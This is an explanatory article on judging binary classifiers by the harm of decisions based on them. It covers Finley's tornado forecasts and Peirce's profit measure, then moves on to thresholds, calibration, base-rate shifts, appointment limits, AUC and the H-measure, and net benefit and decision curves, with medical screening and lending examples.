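# Evaluating classifiers by the harm of the decisions made from them

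## What has to happen before a classifier's mistake harms someone?

A classifier is a procedure, usually a computer program, that sorts cases into those that have some condition and those that do not. The condition may be a tumour, a threat of violence in an online post, or a loan that will not be repaid. Hospitals, lenders, police forces and online platforms use classifiers to help decide whom to test, refuse, question or ban. Researchers usually evaluate a classifier by running it on cases with known answers and counting how often it is right. An older approach, which goes back to arguments over weather forecasts in the 1880s, is to assess the benefits of acting on correct alarms and the harm of acting on false ones. The two approaches can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders.

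### From score to harm

A classifier takes facts about a case and produces a *score*, a number that people often read as the probability that the condition is present. The *deployer* (the hospital, lender, police force or platform that uses the model) chooses a *threshold* and acts on every case that scores at or above it. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) writes this rule as s(x) ≥ τ, where x is the facts, s(x) is the score and τ is the threshold. The deployer can change τ at any time without changing the model.

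Suppose a blood test shows that a man has a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein that tends to rise with prostate cancer. A model gives him a 12% chance of having the disease. His hospital offers a biopsy to every man who scores 10% or more, so he has one, and it finds no cancer. He has gone through an unpleasant procedure, with some risk of infection, for no benefit.

If a better model would have given him 30%, the error in his score is large but makes no difference to him, because he gets the same biopsy either way. If it would have given him 9%, the error is small, but he had the biopsy only because of it. And if the hospital is only trying the model out and stores the scores where no doctor sees them, even a very wrong score can't hurt him, because it doesn't change what his doctors do.

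Missed cases cause harm in a similar way. A man with cancer who scores 4% gets no biopsy, and he is harmed because he misses the treatment he would otherwise have had. If his doctor had already booked a biopsy for some other reason, the low score would not harm him.

A correct score can also lead to harm, because the harm comes from the action taken on it. Some prostate tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause any trouble. A model may correctly give a man with such a tumour a high score, a biopsy may confirm it, and a surgeon may then remove his prostate and leave him with erectile dysfunction. Likewise, a judge who correctly expects a defendant to miss a hearing can jail him or have someone phone him the day before, and the prediction is equally good in both cases.

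An evaluation should therefore judge the model together with its *decision policy*, the full rule for getting from a score to an action. The policy includes the threshold, the action and any human review in between, as in "Biopsy at 10% or above, unless the urologist advises against it." Two hospitals can buy the same model, adopt different policies and do very different amounts of harm.

A 10% threshold also works as intended only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that about 20 in every 100 men who score 20%, for example, turn out to have cancer. If only 5 in 100 do, the hospital is sending men for biopsy whose risk is much lower than it intended. *Decision curve analysis*, a statistics paper on a medical evaluation method of that name, cites a comparison by Nam and colleagues of two models for men with raised antigen levels. One model was better at distinguishing men with cancer from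 those without, but its probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. A clinic can't determine from either fact alone which model will leave its patients better off.

Once the deployer has set the threshold, every case has one of four outcomes. A man the hospital flags is a *true positive* if he has cancer and a *false positive*, or false alarm, if he doesn't. A man it doesn't flag is a *false negative*, or miss, if he has cancer and a *true negative* if he doesn't. True negatives are by far the most common outcome in most screening. A dispute in 1884 concerned how much they should count, and the data from it are still the clearest example for learning the remaining terms.

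### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the national weather service, tried to forecast tornadoes. Twice a day he studied the surface weather maps and judged whether conditions in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States were favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes, in most cases over the next eight hours. His judgement that a map looked bad enough took the place of both a numerical score and a threshold. A tornado forecast counted as correct if at least one funnel cloud passed clearly within the district in that time. Finley published the results in July and reported that more than 95% of his forecasts had been right.

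Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the figures for all three months into a single table.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were right, is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Four other quantities from the same table make the forecasts look much worse.

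| Term | Meaning | Finley's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases that have the condition | 51 of 2,803, or 1.8% |
| Sensitivity | Share of cases with the condition that the classifier flags | 28 of 51, or 55% |
| False positive rate | Share of cases without the condition that it flags | 72 of 2,752, or 2.6% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged cases that have the condition | 28 of 100, or 28% |

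Specificity, a term common in medicine, is one minus the false positive rate, and here it is 97.4%. The last two rows of the table show that Finley raised a false alarm on fewer than 3 in every 100 quiet occasions, but that 72 of his 100 alarms were false. Quiet occasions outnumbered tornadoes by 54 to 1, so false alarms on even a small fraction of them outnumbered the hits.

A month after Finley's article, a letter writer in *Science* who signed only as "G" pointed out that the high percentage came mostly from successful predictions of no tornado. "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season", G wrote, and still be right about 95% of the time (quoted in Beh, 2024, *Looking Into the i of the Storm*). In September Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist who Beh suspects was "G", calculated the figure for Finley's own forecasts. A forecaster who ignored the weather and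 never predicted a tornado would have been right on 2,752 of 2,803 occasions, or 98.2%, which is higher than Finley's percentage.

Gilbert traced the trouble to the assumption that forecasting a rare event and forecasting its absence are equally difficult. He left out the correct negatives and divided the hits by the number of occasions when a tornado was forecast or seen, which gave 28 out of 123, or 23%. He then subtracted the hits that a forecaster would get by issuing 100 alarms at random, a little under two, which lowered the figure to 22%. Gilbert still thought the forecasts showed encouraging progress, and they do look much better than chance. But a measure of skill isn't enough to decide whether a town that receives one of these forecasts should act on it.

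### Peirce's reply

The logician and philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce joined the discussion that November with a short note in *Science*, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, which contains two measures.

One is an index of what Peirce called the science of the method. Imagine that an infallible witness answers a fraction i of the questions, and that an utterly ignorant witness answers the rest, calling out "tornado" at some fixed rate j. Together they catch every tornado in the infallible witness's share, plus the ones that the ignorant witness hits by luck, so their sensitivity is i + (1 − i)j. On quiet occasions only the ignorant witness ever raises the alarm, and the false positive rate is (1 − i)j. Subtract the second from the first and the luck cancels:

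i = sensitivity − false positive rate

For Finley this gives 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. We would expect his record if the infallible witness had answered 52% of the questions and the ignorant one had answered the rest, predicting a tornado about once in every 18. A forecaster who always or never predicts a tornado scores zero. As Beh notes, the statistician W. J. Youden arrived at the same index in 1950 for diagnostic tests, and in medicine it is named after him.

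Peirce's other measure is the average profit per prediction, and Murphy thinks it quite possibly the first analytical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts. Let p be the profit from acting on a correct tornado forecast and l the loss from acting on a false alarm. Then, in the form that *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast radiotherapy, gives it:

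average profit = (p × true positives − l × false positives) / number of cases

Misses do not appear in the formula, but they still count, since each one is a p that nobody collected. The ratio p/l is therefore the *harm ratio*: how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. (Someone who prefers to count damage can add up misses and false alarms, weight each by how bad it is, and average over all cases to get the *expected harm*.)

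With Finley's numbers the profit is (28p − 72l) / 2,803, while a forecaster who never predicts a tornado earns zero. Finley therefore does better whenever p/l is greater than 72/28, or about 2.6. Acting on his forecasts is clearly worthwhile if the profit from a timely warning is ten times the loss from a false alarm, but people would do better to ignore him if it is only twice the loss.

The formula also shows what went wrong with the percentages. If p equals l, Finley finishes 44 units behind the silent forecaster over 2,803 forecasts. That is 1.6 percentage points, the gap between 96.6% and 98.2%. Accuracy is therefore Peirce's profit, plus a constant, under the assumption that a missed tornado is only as bad as a needless alarm, which hardly anyone believes. Flores and colleagues make the same point about classifiers in general. Accuracy fits the case in which both errors are equally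 bad, which they consider rare in practice. Yet when they surveyed papers from three 2024 conferences, they found that more than half of those that evaluated such classifiers at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, reported accuracy.

Peirce's own index also has a built-in trade-off between hits and false alarms, though a less obvious one. It divides the hits by 51 and the false alarms by 2,752, so one extra hit makes up for 54 extra false alarms. That might be about right for a killer storm, but the index doesn't ensure it, because the figure of 54 comes from how rare tornadoes were that spring, not from what they did to people.

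The values of p and l depend on the action taken on a forecast. If a warning sends families down to the cellar for an hour, a false alarm does little harm. If it stops the trains and closes the mills across a whole district, the harm from the same 72 false alarms could easily outweigh the benefit of the 28 hits. A meteorologist named Curtis saw part of this in 1887, when he proposed forecasting for a movable area of 400 by 600 miles instead of fixed districts. He observed that a larger area would contain more of the tornadoes but might be less useful if the number of people alarmed grew faster than the number who benefited. Curtis was also still arguing for announcing tornado predictions to the public. Finley's had been experimental, so his false alarms probably frightened few people and his hits probably saved few. The profit in Peirce's formula is what the forecasts would have been worth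 to someone who acted on them.

Choosing a metric by intuition can still favour the classifier that leads to worse outcomes. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) describes an invented factory where one kind of mistake costs much more than the other, so the true-negative rate (another name for specificity) seems the obvious metric to compare. The classifier with the higher rate earns $4.70 per component, while its rival earns $7.30. In an invented medical case from the same paper, most of the usual metrics favour one classifier, but patients would live more than six months longer on average if their doctors used the other.

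Peirce's formula does not account for what people would have done without the forecast. A farmer who can already see the storm coming gains little from a correct warning. In an 1890 discussion of the Signal Service's rain forecasts, Nichols argued that "the proper test of the service is its value to the community". To find that value, Nichols compared the gains and losses of people who followed the forecasts with those of people who relied on experience and weather signs.

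The idea of valuing forecasts by their use returned to meteorology in 1922, when Ångström compared the cost of taking precautions with the loss from being caught without them. Thompson and Brier used the same model in 1955. By then, von Neumann and Morgenstern had made maximising expected value a familiar principle of decision theory. In medicine, the idea is now best known through decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. Its central quantity, net benefit, is Peirce's average profit divided by p.

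## How do error rates, base rates and thresholds combine into harm?

A hospital can work out the harm from a model before adopting it, using the model's sensitivity and false positive rate, the local prevalence of the disease, and the harm ratio m. It usually has the two rates from a trial elsewhere and an estimate of the prevalence. Peirce's profit formula can't be applied this early because it uses counts of hits, misses and false alarms, which the hospital doesn't yet have for its own patients.

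Suppose a health service wants to screen 100,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have, and can buy one of two models. Model A has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Model B has a sensitivity of 60%, but its false positive rate is 1%.

### Harm per person

With rates in place of counts, the formula for expected harm per person is:

expected harm = base rate × miss rate × harm of a miss + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate × harm of a false alarm

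A classifier's expected harm per person is the base rate times the miss rate (one minus the sensitivity) times the harm of a miss, plus the proportion of negatives times the false alarm rate times the harm of a false alarm. Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* compares classifiers with the same formula. Harm can be measured in false alarms, so that a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss counts as m. Suppose 1% of a population of 100,000 are positive, and model A misses 10% of them and raises false alarms for 5% of the rest. If m is 50, the model's expected harm is 0.01 × 0.10 × 50 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.0995 per person, or 9,950 for the whole population.

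| 100,000 people, 1% ill | Model A | Model B | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 990 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 94.95% | 98.61% | 99% |
| PPV | 15% | 38% | none flagged |
| Harm if m = 50 | 9,950 | 20,990 | 50,000 |
| Harm if m = 10 | 5,950 | 4,990 | 10,000 |

At m = 50, accuracy ranks the three options in exactly the wrong order, for the same reason that it favoured the silent forecaster over Finley. Populations this lopsided are not unusual. Provost and Fawcett report that ratios of 100 to 1 are common in fraud detection and that some applications exceed a million to one.

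The health service can choose between the models without an exact value of m. Model A catches 300 more cases than model B and raises 3,960 more false alarms, which is 13.2 extra false alarms for each extra case. Model A therefore does less harm than B if a miss is more than 13.2 times as harmful as a false alarm, and more harm if m is below 13.2. People whose estimates of m range from 20 to 200 would all choose A. Neither model is worth using if m is below 1.65, where flagging nobody does the least harm, or above about 940, where flagging everybody does.

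If both models are used in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, and their error rates stay the same, A misses 1,000 cases and raises 4,500 false alarms per 100,000 patients, while B misses 4,000 and raises 900. The crossover falls to 3,600 / 3,000, or 1.2. With m fixed at 10, B was the better choice for the general population (4,990 against 5,950), but in the clinic it does almost three times as much harm as A (40,900 against 14,500). A becomes the better choice above a base rate of only 1.3%, so an ordinary error in estimating how common the disease is could lead the service to buy the wrong model.

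B has the higher PPV in the clinic too, at 87% compared with 67% for A, so comparing PPVs doesn't show the switch. PPV includes only people who got an alarm, which leaves out the 3,000 extra patients whom B misses.

### Where to put the threshold

Sensitivity and false positive rate describe a model at one threshold. A deployer who can move the threshold can use the same reasoning about harm to decide where to set it.

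Take one person with a calibrated score of p. If the service flags her, the expected harm is 1 − p, the chance that she is healthy. If it doesn't, the expected harm is p × m. Flagging is at least as good whenever 1 − p ≤ pm, which rearranges to

p ≥ 1 / (1 + m)

At m = 50 the best threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so the service should flag even people who are 98% likely to be healthy. The best threshold rises to about 9% at m = 10 and to 50% at m = 1. The same rule can be used to work out the value of m that a threshold implies. The hospital that offered a biopsy to every man who scored 10% or more was acting as if one missed cancer were as bad as nine needless biopsies.

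The base rate does not appear in the rule because a calibrated score already reflects it. Flores and colleagues reach the same threshold with calculus. Lowering the threshold slightly flags a few more people, some ill and some healthy, and the deployer should stop lowering it when the added harm to the healthy equals the harm avoided for the ill.

Some models produce scores that rank people sensibly but aren't probabilities. For these the deployer can use the *ROC curve*, a graph (from wartime radar research) of sensitivity against false positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low. A small step along the curve avoids misses worth base rate × m × the gain in sensitivity, and adds false alarms worth (1 − base rate) × the rise in the false positive rate. The best point is where these balance, and there the slope of the curve is

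slope = (1 − base rate) / (base rate × m)

For the general population at m = 50, the break-even slope is 99/50, or about 2. The service should keep lowering the threshold as long as each extra percentage point in the false positive rate adds at least two points of sensitivity. Switching from model B to model A raises sensitivity by 30 points and the false positive rate by 4, a slope of 7.5, so the switch is well worth making.

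Provost and Fawcett use these slopes to narrow down the classifiers before anyone has decided how harmful each mistake is. They plot every classifier on one graph and draw a convex boundary around the upper left of the points. A classifier inside the boundary can't be the least harmful one at any base rate or harm ratio, so the deployer can discard it. In their example, healthy cases outnumber the others five to one. The slope is 5 if the two mistakes are equally bad and 1/5 if a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, and a different classifier is least harmful in each case.

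### When correct decisions also have costs

The formula so far relies on simplifying assumptions: correct decisions cause no harm, harms add up across people, and each case is independent of the others.

The assumption about correct decisions is easy to drop. A man whose cancer the model catches still has to go through treatment. Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, gives a version with a cost for each of the four outcomes:

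expected cost = base rate × [sensitivity × C(hit) + miss rate × C(miss)] + (1 − base rate) × [false positive rate × C(false alarm) + specificity × C(correct negative)]

Bench also adds a fixed cost for screening each person, which has no effect on the best threshold. The threshold rule survives if m becomes a ratio of differences:

m = [C(miss) − C(hit)] / [C(false alarm) − C(correct negative)]

This agrees with the general formula in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025). The numerator of m is how much worse it is to miss a case than to catch it. In Ångström's weather problem, for example, a farmer might pay $10 to protect a crop, whether or not a storm comes, and lose $100 if a storm hits the crop unprotected. Then m is (100 − 10) / (10 − 0), or 9, and the farmer should protect the crop once the chance of a storm reaches 10%.

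Bench applied the formula to wearable devices that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. In what Bench calls a toy model, which counts only monetary costs, the best threshold was 38% for people with a 2.5% risk of stroke in the year after a missed diagnosis, 29% for those with a 3.7% risk, and 22% for those with a 5.5% risk. A single threshold would therefore be wrong for most of a device's wearers.

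The costs of the four possible outcomes must be measured from the same baseline. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out an error in the costs supplied with a German loan dataset, which were 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for approving a bad one and 0 for either correct decision. A refusal leaves the bank's money where it was, whoever the applicant is, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. Measured from the bank's position before the decision, a refusal costs 0, a good loan earns 1 and a bad loan loses 5.

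Both versions give m = 5 and so the same threshold, but their totals differ. Elkan compares a bank that has one customer of each of the four types with a bank that has four customers who all repay. The second bank is 8 better off, but the gap is 6 under the published costs. A lender using those costs could choose correctly between two models for the same applicants and still misjudge how much it would lose if its applicants became riskier.

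Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's card fraud example, refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses it $20 if the customer is honest. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is at least 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it is at least 3.8%.

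The other two assumptions are harder to do without. A missed case of an infectious disease can lead to more cases, and a nurse who has answered 20 false alarms may ignore the next one, so the harm of a mistake can depend on other mistakes. Even the number of cases can be unclear. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied a model that hundreds of US hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scores every patient every 15 minutes. When the researchers counted each hospital stay once, the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each correct one. When they counted each prediction separately, it was about 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one. The second count is probably closer to what staff face.

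Many hospitals mute an alarm for some hours after it goes off. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the model became barely better than chance at predicting which patients would soon develop sepsis. They think early false alarms were muting later, correct ones.

### When the scores are wrong

The 1/(1 + m) rule requires scores that match the actual rates of illness, at least near the threshold. At m = 50 the threshold is about 2%. Suppose the model gives a group of people a score of 3% when only 1% of them are ill. The service flags them, which causes an expected harm of 0.99 per person, whereas not flagging them would cause 0.50. The *regret*, here the extra harm compared with the best decision the service could make from the same scores, is 0.49 per person. If the model gives a group 80% when 30% of them are ill, there is no regret, because flagging them is still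 the best decision.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove this in general. If the error puts the group on the wrong side of the best threshold, the regret is (1 + m) times the distance between the group's true rate and that threshold, in units of the harm from one false alarm. Otherwise, the regret is zero. They also show that the deployer can remove this regret by correcting the scores or moving the threshold, provided the true rate never falls as the score rises. Both repairs take the same work, since each requires finding out how often the predicted event happens at each score.

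Neither repair helps when the model gives the same score to people with different risks. A group with a true rate of 1% might contain a few people at 4% and many at 0.5%. At m = 50 the service should flag only the people at 4%, but it can't identify them from their scores. In the extreme case, a model that gives all 100,000 people a score of 1% is perfectly calibrated, but its harm is 50,000, the same as flagging nobody.

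The way a deployer picks thresholds can determine which model is better. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) compared a naive Bayes model with a decision tree, averaging the loss over all possible cost ratios. Treating the scores as probabilities and setting the threshold from the costs gave a loss of 0.328 for naive Bayes and 0.231 for the tree. Using the scores only to rank cases, and letting the costs determine what share to flag, gave 0.188 for naive Bayes and 0.248 for the tree. Elkan notes that naive Bayes scores tend to be too close to 0 or 1 while still putting cases in the right order, which fits this result. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that a model has no expected loss until someone specifies how to choose the threshold.

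### When the population changes

A change in the base rate after deployment upsets calibration too. Suppose the health service tunes a model to the general population, where 1% are ill, and then uses it in the clinic, where 10% are. The odds of being ill rise 11-fold, from 1:99 to 1:9. Every patient's true odds are then 11 times what the score implies, so a patient with a score of 2% has an 18% chance of being ill. If the clinic keeps the old scores and the old 2% threshold, it treats a miss as about 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of the 50 times it intended.

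The correction is to multiply every patient's odds by 11. Elkan proved an equivalent formula, which holds if the model's inputs have the same distribution among ill people in both places, and likewise among healthy people. The clinic needs only an estimate of its new base rate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that a clinic unsure of its base rate should set upper and lower bounds on it and check that the model is calibrated over the corresponding range of scores.

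Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested this kind of correction on 30 medical imaging tasks. They trained a neural network for each task and then changed the mix of cases, so that the most common class outnumbered the rarest by up to ten to one. Calibration got worse as the mix moved further from the original, and thresholds tuned on the original mix no longer suited the new one. Recalibrating to the new base rates cut the expected cost, which counted all mistakes as equally bad, by 25% on average. Of 53 recent papers that used the same data, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

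Real hospitals differ in more than their base rates. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the sepsis model from Tuttle's study at four US health systems, which had each tuned it to their own patients. They found the score, out of 100, at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | False positive rate | PPV |
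|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

MetroHealth has less than half of Michigan's sepsis rate but a higher PPV, because its false positive rate is a quarter of Michigan's. If the hospitals differed only in base rate, PPV would be higher where sepsis was more common. The odds correction adjusts only for base rates, so each hospital has to measure its own error rates.

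Those rates can also change while the threshold stays the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21% between three weeks before and three weeks after the first local case of COVID-19. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients by then, but 43% more alerts. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* describes a slower change at one hospital. False alarms for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis rose gradually over the years although the diseases were no more common, probably because staff were recording more observations per patient. Bench caused a much larger change by adding random noise to the heartbeat recordings. With the threshold still at 50%, false alarms rose from 409 to 3,746 in the same 15,377 recordings.

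### When there are only so many appointments

Suppose the health service has 2,000 appointments for follow-up tests. At a 1% base rate, model A flags 5,850 people. If the service picks 2,000 of them at random, it will find about 308 of the 1,000 cases. Model B flags 1,590 people, who all get an appointment, and 600 of them are ill. So at m = 50, B is much the better choice with this limit, although A was better without it.

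If a fixed number of people, K, will get an appointment whatever happens, the choice of model doesn't depend on m. Each extra case among the K means one fewer miss and one fewer false alarm, so the best model is the one that puts the most cases in the top K. Flores and colleagues make the same point, provided that more than K people would benefit from being seen. If fewer than K people score above 1/(1 + m), the service should leave some appointments empty.

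The service can do slightly better by combining the models. If it uses A for about 10% of people, chosen at random, and B for the rest, it fills all 2,000 places and finds about 629 cases. Provost and Fawcett prove that such a mixture does at least as well as any single classifier on the list, for any K. If model A's full scores are available, the service should also try raising A's threshold until only 2,000 people pass it, which might beat the mixture.

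The service could also hire more staff. With 5,850 appointments, it could follow up everyone model A flags and find 900 cases. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares spending on screening capacity with spending on better predictions, and concludes that prediction is not always the most important part of such a programme.

### When there are more than two actions

Many deployers have a third option, passing the case to a person. Suppose m is 10, and a review by a specialist does half as much harm as a false alarm and is always right. Leaving someone alone has an expected harm of 10p, flagging has 1 − p and a review has 0.5. The review is therefore the least harmful option for scores between 5% and 50%. These two thresholds replace the single threshold of 9%, and the specialist handles everyone between them. This range narrows if the specialist is sometimes wrong,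 and disappears if a review does more than about 0.91 times the harm of a false alarm. A policy with more steps, such as a letter, a phone call and a visit, works in the same way, with a boundary wherever two neighbouring actions have the same expected harm.

The cases most worth reviewing are those near the threshold, which may be far from 50%. Bench compared two rules for discarding doubtful heartbeat readings, assuming the wearer could repeat the measurement with almost no trouble. One rule discarded the readings with scores closest to 50%, and the other discarded those with the highest expected harm. The second rule generally did better when one mistake was much worse than the other and the device kept most of its readings, but its advantage varied with the amount of noise.

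Setting each extra threshold also requires data. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) examines a triage scheme that clears some cases automatically and sends the rest to human reviewers. After the base rate changed, the scheme needed at least nine positive cases from the new population to set one of its thresholds. A sample of 31 cases would contain about seven positives on average, and samples of 45 had fewer than nine 22% of the time. Without enough positive cases, the scheme could not safely clear many people, and most of the work stayed with the reviewers.

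## Which scores measure the decision and not only the prediction?

Most published evaluations sum up a classifier in one number, which researchers can usually calculate without stating a harm ratio. In the screening example, model B has higher accuracy than model A (98.6% against 95.0%), but A has a higher AUC (0.925 against 0.795), the usual metric in medical machine learning. Neither result depends on how bad the disease is or what the follow-up test involves. Yet A does less harm than B only if a miss is more than 13.2 times as bad as a false alarm, so choosing between them by either metric involves an unstated assumption about m.

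### What researchers report

Flores and colleagues used the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to read 2,610 papers from the 2024 ICML, FAccT and CHIL conferences (CHIL covers machine learning in health). Among the papers with binary classifiers, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, only 33.6% reported accuracy, while 78.8% reported AUC. The area under the curve of PPV against sensitivity appeared in 8.7% of these papers at ICML, 2.9% at FAccT and 27.7% at CHIL. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score or log loss, which compare predicted probabilities with what happened.

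The figures for accuracy and AUC are probably about right. The pattern held with a larger language model, and the researchers found no problem with these two metrics when they checked a handful of papers themselves. The survey is less informative about rarer metrics because Haiku had to summarise each paper using a list of 12 metric names, which did not include net benefit.

Flores and colleagues express the harm ratio as a number c between 0 and 1. A false alarm does harm c and a miss does harm 1 − c, so m = (1 − c)/c. For a calibrated model, c is also the best threshold. When c = 1/2, the two errors are equally harmful, and accuracy equals one minus twice the expected harm.

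### AUC and the model's own scores

AUC stands for the area under the ROC curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nobody has to pick a threshold, and two researchers with the same data will get the same answer. (For A and B, with only one threshold each, the area is the average of sensitivity and specificity.)

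Critics have long complained that ROC curves can cross. When they do, the model with the larger area under its curve can be worse at every threshold anyone would use. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) cites a comparison on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that was best along the whole curve.

Hand's own objection goes further. Take a calibrated model, draw a person at random, and use her score as the threshold. That threshold is the right one for a single harm ratio. Work out the model's expected harm at that threshold and harm ratio, with c and 1 − c as the two harms. Do the same for everybody and take the average. The result is

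average harm = 2 × base rate × (1 − base rate) × (1 − AUC)

Ranking models by AUC is therefore the same as ranking them by average harm, with each harm ratio m weighted by how many people get the corresponding score. If a model gives almost everyone a score of about 2%, its AUC mostly reflects the harm it would do if m were 49. If a rival gives many of the same people 50%, its AUC partly reflects the harm at m = 1. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers. The harm of missing a cancer depends on the patient and the treatment, not on which software the hospital uses.

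Hand proposed a replacement, the *H-measure*, which averages harm using the same weights for every model. It runs from 0 for a useless model to 1 for a perfect one. Ideally, users choose the weights from their knowledge of the problem. For users who can't, Hand suggested a default that he admitted was arbitrary. Its weights peak where the two kinds of mistake are equally bad and fall to zero where only one of them matters.

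That default suits screening badly because it puts only 2.8% of the weight on harm ratios of 9 or more, and about 0.1% on ratios of 50 or more. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposes a different default for data in which one class is much rarer than the other. But any default has to be chosen without knowing what the classifier will be used for.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri defended AUC against Hand's criticism in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. In later work on threshold choice, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that AUC measures average loss, with the same weights for every model, if the deployer uses the scores only to rank people and sets the share to flag according to the costs. Under that policy, their naive Bayes model beat the decision tree, and it also had the higher AUC (0.79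 against 0.67). With the threshold left at 50%, the tree had the lower loss (0.375 against 0.510).

This justifies AUC mathematically, but few deployers would want the policy, which flags a share of people equal to m/(1 + m) whatever the base rate. At m = 50, the health service would have to flag 98% of the population to look for a disease that 1% of people have.

### When the number of places is fixed

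AUC makes more sense for a service that can see only a limited number of people and doesn't yet know how many. Hand notes that if every capacity from nobody to everybody is equally likely, the average sensitivity is (base rate / 2) + (1 − base rate) × AUC. For a disease with a 1% base rate, that is almost the same as the AUC. Flores and colleagues recommend AUC for this situation. But the average includes capacities that no real service would have, such as enough follow-up tests for 90% of the population.

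If the service knows it has K places and will fill them all, the best model is the one with the most cases among its K highest-scoring people, whatever the harm ratio. This is measured by *precision at K*, the share of those K people who are ill. With the 2,000 appointments in the earlier example, precision at K is about 15% for model A and 30% for model B.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Most deployers have no fixed quota and decide about each person separately. For them, net benefit measures the decision directly, and the analyst has to state a threshold to calculate it:

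net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of people and t is the threshold. The last factor converts false alarms into the same units as cases found. If the deployer sets t at 1/(1 + m), the factor is 1/m, so at m = 50, 50 false alarms cancel out one case found.

Model A finds 900 cases per 100,000 people and raises 4,950 false alarms. At m = 50, the false alarms offset 4,950/50 = 99 of those cases, which leaves 801, or 0.0080 per person. At m = 10, they offset 495 and leave 405.

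| Net benefit per person | m = 50 (threshold 2%) | m = 10 (threshold 9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0080 | 0.0041 |
| Model B | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |
| Act on all | −0.0098 | −0.0890 |
| Act on none | 0 | 0 |

At a harm ratio of m = 50, choosing A over B is worth as much as finding 221 more cases per 100,000 people with no more false alarms. At m = 10, choosing B over A is worth 96 more cases per 100,000. Net benefit equals the base rate minus (expected harm / m), so at any fixed m it ranks models in the same order as expected harm.

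A *decision curve* repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds. The analyst follows these steps:

1. Choose the range of thresholds that reasonable patients and doctors might want.
2. At each threshold in the range, flag everyone who scores at or above it and count the true and false positives.
3. Calculate the net benefit and plot it above that threshold.
4. Add one line for acting on everybody and another for acting on nobody.

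The line for acting on nobody is flat at zero. The line for acting on everybody starts at the base rate when the threshold is zero and falls as false alarms count for more. It reaches zero where the threshold equals the base rate, which is 1% in the screening example, and is negative at higher thresholds. Where a model's curve is below either line, the model does worse than a policy that needs no model. Accuracy and AUC don't include this comparison.

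Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the vertical axis "benefit" and the horizontal axis "preference", because readers often misunderstand the plots. The preference is a view about harm, since each threshold implies a value of m.

If one model has the highest curve across the whole range, everyone in that range can use it without agreeing on m. If the curves cross inside the range, the deployer needs to know more about m. The curves for models A and B, with their flags held fixed, cross at a threshold of 7%.

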